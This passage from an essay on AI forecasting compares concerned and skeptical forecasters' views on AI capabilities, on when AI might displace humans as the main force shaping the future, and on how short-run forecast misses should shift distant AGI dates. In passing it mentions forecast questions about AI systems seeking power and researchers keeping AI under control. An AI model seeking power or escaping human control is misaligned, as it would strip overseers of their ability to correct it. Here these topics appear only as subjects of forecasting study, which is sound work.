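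The real participants found few questions where their near-term forecasts differed that much and they cared about the answer. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could keep AI under control, and the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Most of the resolved forecasts above were about progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which did not seem to matter much to either group.

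The concerned group and the skeptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of thought. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, their median answers were four centuries apart, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The organizers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the figures can't show how common either view is.

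### From short-run errors to distant dates

How far forecasters should move a distant date after a short-run surprise depends on what caused the surprise. Suppose a panel's median for AGI is 2050 and, in 2026, AI reaches a milestone six months early. If this was a one-off gain and progress then continues at the expected pace, the median should move only to mid-2049. If progress is twice as fast as the panel assumed and stays that way, the remaining 24 years shrink to 12 and the median should move to 2038. If the milestone has little to do with AGI, the date shouldn't move at all. The early result alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

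Several errors in the same direction are more informative than one. Median forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and LEAP's programming question, so an organizer with a similar panel has good reason to suspect that its next few test-score forecasts will also be too low. The case for moving a median AGI date in the 2050s earlier is much weaker, because AGI also requires progress that these tests don't measure. Moving such a date forward by a few years would be reasonable, but replacing it with the early minority's date would not, since Epoch's survey, the only one here that compared the accuracy of forecasters who expected early and late dates, found no clear difference.

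A planner might also adjust a distant date by two or three years because of a missed test score, when a new definition or a few different respondents could move that date by decades. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the tournament's median domain expert gave a 46% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey shortly afterwards, which defined AGI differently, the median domain expert gave it a 20% chance by 2070. Only five domain experts answered the Bostrom question and 23 answered the survey, so some of the difference comes from who replied.

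More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five domain experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he has said so, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he hasn't. In that second case, both groups could leave their forecasts for 2050 almost unchanged.
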